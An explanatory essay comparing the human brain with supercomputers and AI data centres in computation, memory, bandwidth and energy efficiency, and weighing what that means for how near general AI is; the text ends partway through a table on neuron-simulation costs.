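# Does the human brain still out-learn and out-think supercomputers, and what does that mean for building general AI?

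## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Popular science writers often claim that the human brain still surpasses every supercomputer at learning and independent thought. Many conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do) must be far off or ruinously expensive. People compared brains with machines well before supercomputers existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) lists telephone switchboards, radio tubes, supercomputers and neural networks among the machines people have compared with the brain, and reports that none "ever measured up".

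What a machine would have to measure up to varies from one writer to the next.

### Two versions of the claim

An older version of the claim, in HowStuffWorks' *Computers and the Human Brain*, is that supercomputers roughly match the brain in computation but fall short in learning and independence. It is part of an article that Strickland (2010) first published as *Will computers overtake humans in intellectual ability?* and that now covers some later machines. HowStuffWorks compares the Sequoia supercomputer, at about 16 quadrillion operations per second, with two estimates for the brain, 100 trillion and 20 quadrillion, and concludes that machines are at least catching up. But it says a supercomputer "can't adapt and learn the way humans can", and "you have to tell a computer what to do". Even IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could only respond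 to input.

Spalding (2026), in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, instead calls the brain a computer "far more powerful than any AI out there" that uses a fraction of a percent of the energy. Her figures come from *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, published by NIST, the US standards institute. In it, NIST researcher Advait Madhavan says the brain performs the equivalent of 10^18 operations per second on 20 watts, while the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge needs 20 megawatts to reach the same speed.

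Those numbers give the brain and Frontier the same computing speed. The millionfold difference is in power consumption, so they support "more efficient" but not "more powerful". The brain's figure is also a rough estimate. When a reader asked how it was measured, Madhavan replied that the calculations were back of the envelope and that published values range from 10^15 to 10^18. At the bottom of that range, Frontier would be a thousand times faster than the brain.

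The Weekly Swarm newsletter *The AGI Lie Won't Die* explicitly makes the same inference, concluding from a comparison of 20 watts with 20 million watts that no supercomputer comes close to competing with the brain. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, the neuroscientist Burnett (2025) complained about a similarly vague comparison in AI's favor, after a news report that Meta wanted to build an AI more powerful than the brain. He pointed out that anything can be more powerful than anything else if nobody cares about the specifics.

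### Four claims and their tests

With the specifics put back, there are four claims here, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

- The brain performs more raw computation than any machine. Testing this takes a figure for the brain, and published estimates run from about 10^13 to 10^21 operations per second, so the answer depends heavily on which one a writer picks.
- The brain uses less power. Watts are easy to measure, but a fair test has to hold the work constant and say whether it counts the energy spent on learning. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman raised the second point in an interview that Planet Earth and Beyond's *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead* attacks at length: it also takes about 20 years of food to train a human. (A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Frontier draws that in some ten minutes.)
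- People learn better. This covers at least two abilities. One is sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The AI researcher Joscha Bach has this in mind when he says, as quoted by Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and still learn better. The other is continual learning, which means picking up lasting knowledge during use without losing what was there before. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* says that a language model's store of knowledge is "frozen" once training ends. To test the first, give people and machines the same unfamiliar task and the same amount of practice. The second needs a follow-up some weeks later, on the new skill and on the old ones.
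- People think independently. Here too writers mean different things. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* objects that AI systems respond to prompts without awareness or intention. Benjamin Grewe, who studies neural learning in Zurich, told UZH News that AI cannot complete tasks completely on its own. Researchers can check Grewe's statement by giving a system a long job and counting how often someone has to step in. A count of that kind says little about awareness.

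### Neurons, synapses and 20 watts

A neuron is a brain cell that signals to other cells. In the simplest mathematical model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, a neuron adds up the activity arriving from its neighbours, weighting some more than others, and fires if the total is high enough. Firing produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another, and the brain stores much of what it learns by making synapses stronger or weaker.

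The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify that figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. The number of synapses is much less certain. Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, a mathematician's note on AI, gives the common range of 10^14 to 10^15. *On human nanoscale synaptome* explains that researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halving the result because each synapse joins two cells. An error in either figure therefore carries through to the total. Two studies cited by Heffernan in *Thoughts on Thinking* estimated about 150 and 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex alone, so the true total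 for the brain is probably somewhat above the bottom of the range.

The brain runs on roughly 20 watts (*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives 15 to 25). It makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its resting energy.

None of these counts measures how much arithmetic a brain does, because nobody knows how much arithmetic a single spike represents. NIST describes experiments from the early 1990s in which the visual system responded to an image within about 100 milliseconds. That is too fast for every neuron involved to wait for a long train of spikes, so some must respond to just a couple. If the exact timing of those few spikes carries information, each one conveys more than a plain on-or-off signal would. Estimates of the brain's computation differ so widely largely because they rest on different assumptions about how much arithmetic a spike represents.

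### Operations, parameters and training

For machines the unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a petaflop machine does 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop machine 10^18. Scientific calculation mostly uses 64-bit numbers, while AI chips do much of their work at 16 bits or fewer. The same silicon can do more operations per second at lower precision, so a 16-bit exaflop takes less hardware than a 64-bit one.

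Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which borrow the idea of weighted connections from the McCulloch and Pitts neuron. Training adjusts their parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. After the network produces an output, a procedure traces any error back through the calculations that led to it and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the developers stop training and use the finished network. This use is called inference, and the parameters usually stay fixed during it.

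Mordecki puts the largest current networks at 10^11 to 10^12 parameters. If a parameter is like a synapse, the brain has between a hundred and ten thousand times as many. He calls such comparisons crude, and one reason for caution is that synapses keep changing while the brain works, so the brain doesn't clearly separate training from inference.

### A supercomputer is only hardware

The machines in these comparisons, Sequoia and Frontier, are supercomputers, which are large installations for scientific calculation. The TOP500 list ranks such machines on a 64-bit benchmark. Companies train and run most leading AI models in AI data centres, which are filled with chips for that purpose and seldom appear on the list. These data centres can also use more power. The commentator Powell, in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, puts a mid-to-large one at 50 to 100 megawatts or more, while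 Heffernan reports 42 megawatts for the fastest machine on the November 2026 TOP500.

A supercomputer can run a weather model or train a neural network, so the claim that it cannot learn is really about the program it runs. When HowStuffWorks wrote that people have to tell computers what to do, it meant software that follows pre-installed instructions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives an example from the 1970s, when researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and coded their answers as hundreds of if-then rules. Nobody writes out a modern neural network's behaviour that way, but people still choose its training data and objective, so part of the complaint, which Ada Lovelace had already made in 1843, may still apply.

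The distinction between hardware and what it has learned is easy to miss in brains, because a brain contains both. An adult brain already has decades of experience stored in its synapses, so it is unfair to compare it with a supercomputer that has no trained model on it. The fair comparison is between a person and an AI system, meaning a trained model running on a large machine with whatever memory and tools its developers have given it.

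The split also limits what a hardware comparison can prove, because a machine can exceed the brain in FLOP/s and still lack the software it needs to think. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, but "given the right software, which may be very hard to create".

### Two definitions of general AI

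Whether general AI is far off also depends on what counts as general AI, and experts disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it had arrived. Their test was generality, and the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser.

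Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, describe a definition under which a true AGI would learn from new experiences in real time, as children and many animals do. They say current models don't meet this standard, since a language model cannot go on to learn to drive a car.

OpenAI's charter gives a third definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is based on results, regardless of how a system acquired its skill. The broad definition at the start of this section, the full range of cognitive work, is also based on results, though Bergmann and Downie reasonably ask which tasks and which people it means. The vagueness has practical effects. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president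 Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

How much the claim about brains matters depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means learning as people learn, then a system that learns less well than people is not AGI by definition. If it means doing the work people do, weaker learning matters only where it stops the system from doing that work.

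### From "brains are better" to "general AI is far off"

Some writers spell the inference out. Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, estimated the brain's computational power, combined the estimate with what he knew of high-performance computing, and concluded that a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by machines that improve themselves) was unlikely this century. His figure was 10^21 FLOP/s, which the reply *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* disputes. Ten years later, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers again argued from the physical reality of computation. Most popular versions leave steps out. With the gaps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

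1. The human brain performs more computation than today's largest machines.
2. The brain does its work on far less power than machines need for comparable work.
3. People learn better than AI systems: they need less experience, and they keep learning without losing what they knew.
4. People think and act independently, while AI systems only carry out instructions.
5. General AI would have to match the brain in whichever of these respects machines now fall short.
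6. Closing the gap would take hardware, electricity, money or discoveries that are far off or very costly.
7. So general AI is distant or very expensive.

Any one of premises 1 to 4 is enough to start the argument, so it is harder to refute than it looks. A writer who drops the claim about raw computation, as HowStuffWorks nearly did, can still argue from learning alone.

The argument then depends heavily on premise 5, which writers seldom state but which has some support. The brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Scientific American that it still has tricks that engineers have not mastered. *Brain Efficiency* argues from physics that if brains are already nearly as efficient as physical law permits, any efficient general AI will have to resemble one. But Bergmann and Downie observe that many of the most capable models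 use the transformer, an architecture that does not strictly imitate brain-like structures, so copying the brain may not be necessary.

The premise is also more plausible for some abilities than for others. A system that did all of a person's cognitive work would still be general AI if it used a million times as much power. High power use can therefore suggest that general AI will be expensive, but it suggests that general AI is distant only if there isn't enough electricity or money to run it.

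Premise 6 covers two quite different obstacles: limited resources and missing ideas. Analysts can at least try to project chips, power stations and budgets, but missing ideas are harder to predict. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever says the field is back in an "age of research", as Transformer reports. They may be right, but showing that an idea is missing does not show how long it will take to find.

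The optimists' version has a similar gap. In *Will My PC Be Smarter Than I Am?*, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the brain's basic computational power by the third decade of this century, and machines with the full range of human skills to follow. He was counting on detailed maps of the brain for the design. If premise 1 is false, the hardware half of his forecast holds, but someone still has to develop the software.

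## How do today's largest computers compare with the brain in computation, memory and power?

The speed of a computer is much less disputed than the speed of a brain. Twice a year, the TOP500 project ranks supercomputers on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In its list of 16 November 2026, TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first with 2.198 exaflop/s (about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s). LineShine took first place in June from El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which is now second with 1.809 exaflop/s. Frontier, Aurora in Illinois and JUPITER Booster in Germany also reach 1 exaflop/s.

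LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts and El Capitan 29.69, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). JUPITER Booster is the most energy-efficient of the five, reaching one exaflop/s on 15.79 megawatts. The machines reached these speeds on an actual calculation. LineShine achieved about 80% of its theoretical peak, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists as 2.736 exaflop/s.

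The list has become a poor guide to where the world's computing power is, though. Only 27 machines joined it in November, the fewest since the project began in 1993, and all 500 together reach 19.57 exaflop/s. In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the organisers explain that growth has shifted to "AI factories".

### The largest AI data centres

Operators rarely publish the computing power of these sites, so the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it. Its analysts find sites in satellite images and building permits, use the size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and infer how many chips that power would support. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed.

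The largest site by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents on 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second, with 1.019 million on 824 megawatts. The next three are the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000). These power figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

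These numbers have wide error bars and go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The page, updated on 6 November, still lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

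Converting H100-equivalents to FLOP/s requires knowing the precision. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the unit by the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, because most frontier training runs now seem to use 8 bits. At 16 bits, the chip's peak speed is half that, about 10^15. Colossus 2 therefore has a peak of roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and nearly twice that at 8 bits.

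### Why a 64-bit exaflop is not a 16-bit exaflop

Colossus 2's 16-bit figure and LineShine's 64-bit one count different kinds of operations, so the ratio between them, almost 700, doesn't mean much. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. The circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip can fit many more short multipliers than long ones. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move.

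How much the extra digits matter depends on the task. NIST gives the example of a rocket trajectory, where a small error at the start becomes a large one later in the flight. A neural network tolerates imprecision better because each unit responds to the combined signal of many neighbours, whose individual errors tend to cancel out.

TOP500 also publishes a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflop/s on it, 9.2 times its ordinary score. A SoftBank machine that uses Nvidia's B200 chips speeds up 24.4 times. LineShine, the fastest machine at 64-bit precision, gains only a factor of 3.6, to 7.92 exaflop/s, and drops to fourth place. It relies entirely on general-purpose processors, while the other exascale machines have accelerators that are especially fast at low precision. So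 no single factor converts 64-bit speeds into low-precision ones.

Low-precision speeds seem fairer for a comparison with the brain, because neurons are noisy and nothing suggests that a synapse works to 16 decimal digits. The usual comparisons take their speeds from the main TOP500 list, so they probably understate how supercomputers compare with the brain.

There is another mismatch, between measured and theoretical speed. The TOP500 figures are measurements, while Epoch's are peaks that real workloads don't reach.

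### How many brains is that?

The table shows each machine's speed divided by three estimates of the brain's speed. The lowest estimate is Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and the highest is Dettmers's 10^21. The middle one, 10^17, lies within the range of published values that Madhavan gave, 10^15 to 10^18.

| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^17 | Brains at 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
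| One H100 | 10^15 (16-bit, peak) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 (64-bit, measured) | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
| El Capitan | 1.8 × 10^18 (64-bit, measured) | 1,800 | 18 | 0.002 |
| El Capitan | 1.7 × 10^19 (mixed, measured) | 17,000 | 170 | 0.02 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 × 10^21 (16-bit, peak) | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 × 10^21 (16-bit, peak) | 1.5 million | 15,000 | 1.5 |

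The claim that the brain out-computes any machine is false by a wide margin on the two lower estimates. It is also false on NIST's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, which is about half of LineShine's speed. For supercomputers, the claim is true only if the brain does more than about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^19 if El Capitan's low-precision speed counts.

On Dettmers's 2015 estimate of 10^21, the supercomputers fall hundreds of times short of one brain, but the two largest AI data centres roughly match it. The comparison can't be more precise, given the errors in Epoch's estimates and the gap between peak and real speed. No machine was close to Dettmers's figure when he published it. ITPro puts the combined capacity of the 96 sites that Epoch was tracking in November at 15.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 16 brains even on his estimate. Epoch thinks its database covers only about 46% of the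 world's AI computing.

Epoch notes that a data centre isn't necessarily devoted to one training run, and that operators often split it among many users and jobs. This applies to every data centre in the table, so although Colossus 2 can do as much arithmetic as a million and a half brains, it isn't a single mind with that much power.

### Memory, bandwidth and wiring

Machines compare less well with the brain on memory than on computation. Nobody knows exactly how much information a synapse stores, but if we assume one byte for convenience, the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses store 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. By the estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the brain, one H100 matches it in arithmetic, but storing the brain's synapses would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s.

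A large enough site has plenty of memory. If Colossus 2 has about 80 gigabytes for each H100-equivalent, its chips hold some 118 petabytes, equal to the memory of about 120 to 1,200 brains. In arithmetic, it matches 1.5 million brains on the low estimate of the brain's computation, so AI hardware has comparatively little memory for the computation it can do.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory, is a tighter limit. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes and do 10^15 operations per second, so it has to perform around 300 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Operators achieve this by answering many users at once, so that each parameter fetched is used for all of them. The brain doesn't have this problem because the strength of a synapse is stored where the signal arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, a conventional machine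 that had to fetch a byte each time a synapse was used would need the bandwidth of about 30 H100s for 10^14 synapses, or 300 for 10^15.

Supercomputers have the same weakness, and TOP500 measures it with a third benchmark, HPCG. It solves a sparse system of equations, in which most of the entries are zero and the machine does very little arithmetic on each number before fetching another. Tom's Hardware describes HPCG as closer to real scientific code than Linpack. LineShine leads this ranking too, but at 22 petaflop/s, 1% of its Linpack speed. Fugaku, an older Japanese machine with a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed, reaches 16 petaflop/s.

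The comparison therefore depends heavily on which benchmark the brain's work resembles. The brain's wiring is sparse, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. If simulating that sort of network runs at HPCG speeds, LineShine equals 22 brains instead of 2,200 at 10^15 operations per second per brain, and about a fifth of a brain instead of 22 at 10^17. Estimates of the brain's computation generally don't specify how much data has to move for each operation, so both the right benchmark and the number of operations are uncertain.

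The connections between chips matter for the same reason. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share it must keep exchanging intermediate results. Epoch's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working with a long document in memory. It accounts for memory size, bandwidth and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian trade-press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the world's capacity on this index grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Epoch estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight H200s, a much bigger advantage than its peak speed would suggest. So chip makers are working on the limits on memory and communication, but when Epoch checked its estimates on a real system, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half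 the predicted throughput.

About half of the brain is white matter, the long insulated fibres that link distant regions, according to *Making BREAD*, a 2019 review of what AI might borrow from biology. Most connections are local, yet any two neurons are only a few steps apart. Signals travel faster between machines than within the brain. Light in a glass fibre covers ten kilometres, roughly the maximum span of a campus that Epoch counts as one data centre, in about 50 microseconds. Even the fastest nerve fibres would need over a millisecond to carry a signal across a head.

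### Is the brain a million times more efficient?

The popular figure, from NIST's comparison with Frontier, depends almost entirely on the assumption that the brain does 10^18 operations per second. LineShine uses about 19 picojoules for each 64-bit operation (42.22 megawatts divided by 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second). An H100, at 700 watts, uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation. The brain's energy per operation is 20 watts divided by the chosen estimate of its operations per second. The table uses femtojoules (10^-15 joules, or a thousandth of a picojoule).

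| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Energy per operation in the brain | Advantage over LineShine | Advantage over one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 20 femtojoules | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 10^17 | 0.2 femtojoules | 100,000 times | 3,500 times |
| 10^18 | 0.02 femtojoules | 1 million times | 35,000 times |
| 10^21 | 0.00002 femtojoules | 1 billion times | 35 million times |

The claim that the brain is "a million times" more energy-efficient is right for one estimate of the brain's computation and one kind of computer. Compared with an AI chip, which is the relevant comparison for AI, the brain's advantage falls to 35,000 times, and with the low estimate of the brain's computation it falls to 35. A whole data centre is slightly less efficient than a bare chip because its servers also power other components. Colossus 2 is 42 times less efficient than a brain at the 10^15 estimate, before counting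 cooling. The bottom row looks doubtful because it would put the energy of each brain operation within a factor of ten of the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a single bit.

Claims about the brain's computing power and its efficiency both depend on the estimate of how much computation it does. A low estimate makes LineShine worth thousands of brains, but it also makes the brain's efficiency advantage modest compared with the popular claim. For the brain to be a billion times more efficient, it would have to do 10^21 FLOP/s. Figures from different rows therefore can't be combined. The brain is more energy-efficient on every row, and this is probably the most reliable part of the whole claim about brains and supercomputers.

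Comparing whole tasks avoids having to estimate how much computation the brain does. NIST says that systems able to beat the best human Go player run on tens of thousands of watts, against the player's 20. That makes the brain perhaps a thousand times or more as energy-efficient, ignoring how strongly each side plays. But the result depends on the task. A person takes several minutes to multiply two 16-digit numbers on paper, and the brain uses several thousand joules in that time. LineShine does the same multiplication for about 2 × 10^-11 joules. This makes it over a hundred trillion times as efficient on that task, but doesn't show that it thinks better than a person. The phrase "the equivalent of an exaflop" leaves out these differences between tasks.

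### Where the brain saves energy

Much of the brain's energy saving comes from inactivity. Riaz notes in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that the brain uses energy where there is something to signal, rather than everywhere all the time. A conventional AI chip usually performs every multiplication, including many that don't affect the result.

Signals between neurons are weak and unreliable, which also seems to save energy. When a spike reaches a synapse in the cortex, the synapse often releases no chemical messenger. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* reports theoretical work in which both the low firing rates and the frequent failures make sense if the brain maximises information per unit of energy. The same research group had tested the idea on the synapse that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the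 brain. A stronger current at that synapse would carry more information in total, but any current larger or smaller than the natural one would carry less information per unit of energy. The synapse therefore seems to have evolved to use energy efficiently rather than to carry as much information as possible.

Most of a neuron's energy goes to transmitting signals across synapses. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites findings that the largest share is used to pump ions back out of the receiving cell after a signal has let them in. A synapse that stays silent saves that energy.

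The brain also saves energy by running slowly. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 billion cycles a second, while a typical neuron fires a few times a second at most. Circuits that switch quickly need higher voltages, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by having tens of billions of them work at once.

An ordinary computer keeps memory and processing separate, and moving data between them takes time and energy, a problem known as the von Neumann bottleneck. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* quotes a review by Dally and colleagues in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. Chips store data they are about to reuse close to the processor, so they don't need a full memory fetch for every operation,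 but they need one often enough that fetching data accounts for most of the energy they use.

The brain would use the same 20 femtojoules per operation if it performed 10^15 operations a second. On that low estimate, neurons are no more energy-efficient at arithmetic than transistors, and the brain's whole advantage would lie in using less energy for everything other than arithmetic. At 10^17 operations a second or more, each of the brain's operations would have to use less energy than the computer's.

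Communication takes a lot of energy in brains, as it does in data centres. Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* (2013) also attributes only a fraction of the brain's 20 watts to computation. The brain limits the energy it uses for communication by keeping most connections local and by packing its wiring in three dimensions, whereas chips are largely flat.

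The brain uses so little energy because an animal has to find every calorie its brain burns. The thalamus study suggests that evolution may have given up computing power to save energy, whereas the owner of a data centre is willing to use more electricity to get an answer sooner.

### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

Neuromorphic chips copy some of these features of the brain. Their artificial neurons communicate by spikes, do nothing until a spike arrives, and store data next to where they process it. If the brain's efficiency comes from its design, such chips should share some of it.

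The best-known large system is Hala Point, which Intel built from its Loihi 2 chips and delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in early 2024. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes it as ten times faster and denser than its predecessor. Intel lists 128 billion synapses and a maximum draw of 2,600 watts. About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain and use some 200 kilowatts. Matching the brain's synapses, even at the low estimate of 10^14, would take nearly 800 of them and about two megawatts, or 100,000 times the brain's power. Hala Point's neurons can run faster than real ones, which narrows the gap, but they are also far simpler.

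Hala Point looks more efficient on ordinary AI work. Intel claims that it performs up to 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about five times the H100's peak, on networks from which Intel had removed most of the connections. Under the generous assumptions that this figure would hold in general use and that the brain does 10^15 operations per second, Hala Point would be within a factor of four of the brain's efficiency.

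Sandia has since installed a second system, NERL Braunfels, which uses SpiNNaker2 chips from SpiNNcloud. Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* compares the system's 175 million neurons to the brain of a small mammal and describes the chips as 18 times more efficient than GPUs (the graphics processors, such as the H100, that most AI runs on). This ratio means little unless we know which task it was measured on, for the same reasons as in the comparison with brains.

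Neuromorphic hardware has so far done fairly specialised work. Sandia's researchers have used Loihi 2 to solve the sparse equations that engineers use to model stresses and flows, which suit hardware that skips zeros. Riaz reports that the Australian firm BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power cameras and sensors. Event cameras, whose pixels respond only when something in the scene changes, already track debris in space. No neuromorphic machine has trained a leading language model, and Riaz expects the chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. Today's AI models were developed on GPUs, which excel at dense, repetitive arithmetic, so a chip that saves energy by skipping work has less to offer them.

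Other projects target different sources of energy use. At NIST, Madhavan works on "race logic", in which the answer depends on which of several signals arrives first. A chip uses energy each time a bit flips between 0 and 1. Race logic needs fewer flips because the timing of one flip can carry more information than a single 0 or 1. It suits problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes changing the software by giving artificial neurons something like the active branches of real ones, so that they need to exchange less data.

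The most ambitious figures are for machines that nobody has built. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a planned design that would fit as many neurons as the human cortex into a two-square-metre box and run at least 250,000 times faster than a brain on 10 kilowatts. It would use hundreds of times less energy than the brain for the same work. These figures are projections from calculations, and Hala Point, the hardware that exists, falls far short of them.

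### Raising a person and training a model

The comparisons so far concern the energy needed to run a brain or a computer. Sam Altman points out that a person's learning also takes energy, including 20 years of food and the evolution of everyone who came before. He thinks the fair comparison is the energy each side needs to answer a question after training, and that AI has probably caught up already by that measure.

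The brain's 3.5 megawatt-hours are only part of the energy a person uses, because food feeds the whole body. The body runs on about 100 watts, which comes to about 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, not counting the energy used for farming, heating or schools.

Developers rarely publish the energy used in a training run, so this comparison assumes a round figure of 100 megawatts for 100 days. That comes to 240,000 megawatt-hours, enough to raise nearly 14,000 people by the food measure or to run almost 70,000 brains for 20 years. Training one person takes far less energy than training one such model, but the developer can copy the finished model as often as it likes, while every new person has to start from the beginning. Spread over 100 million users, the run comes to 2.4 kilowatt-hours each, or what a brain uses in five days. This is the strongest part of Altman's case, and it doesn't depend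 on any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

His second step is less well supported. In 2025 he put an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in one minute. If a person would need ten minutes to write the same answer, the model uses less energy than the person's brain. But the figure is a company's own average for 2025, and an AI agent that works for hours on a programming task uses far more.

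The comparison also leaves out how much energy each additional question uses. The brain's power use hardly rises when it concentrates, so asking a person a question adds almost nothing to the world's energy consumption, while each query to a model adds all the energy needed to process it. People would also eat whether or not anyone needed their answers, and 20 years of upbringing does much more than prepare them to answer questions. Many people find it distasteful to count a childhood as training energy, and *Sam Altman Is Dangerously Brain-Dead* is one of the angrier replies. Even for someone who accepts counting it that way, the extra electricity is what matters for a power grid, and the person's 20 years are irrelevant to that measure.

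The copying argument also has limits. Developers replace their models within months, so they have to repeat the training, and they also spend resources on experiments and failed runs that never reach a user. If we count evolution among the resources needed to train a person, we should count it for language models too, because they learn from text that people wrote and so benefit from the evolution and upbringing of its writers.

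## Can a supercomputer simulate a human brain, and would general AI need one that could?

Supercomputers can already run networks with as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones, but none of these networks thinks. Nobody knows how the neurons in a human brain connect to each other, so researchers have to invent most of the wiring, and a faster machine wouldn't solve that.

### Simulation and emulation

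*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by any method. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory, if the writer had one.

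Researchers have used supercomputers to run what they call brain simulations. Most of the large ones produce neuron-like activity at the scale of a brain, but they don't reproduce what any particular person would say or do.

### What it costs to model a neuron

The simplest common model of a neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It tracks only the voltage across the cell's membrane, which rises as input arrives and otherwise leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Simulating one neuron this way takes about 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time.

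The Hodgkin-Huxley model, based on experiments on a squid's giant nerve fibre, also represents what makes the voltage change. It tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane, and these open and close at rates that depend on the voltage. The model reproduces the shape of real spikes but needs a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

In their basic form, both models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides it into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current between neighbouring ones. It can therefore represent events inside one branch of the cell, such as a response that occurs only when two inputs arrive together. Researchers think two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but some models use thousands.

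The table scales these amounts of computation up to 86 billion neurons running in real time, on the assumption that the computation needed for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron rises in proportion to its number of compartments.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons | H100s at 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 | 0.3 to 3 |
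| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | about 300 to 1,200 | 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 | 30 to 100 |
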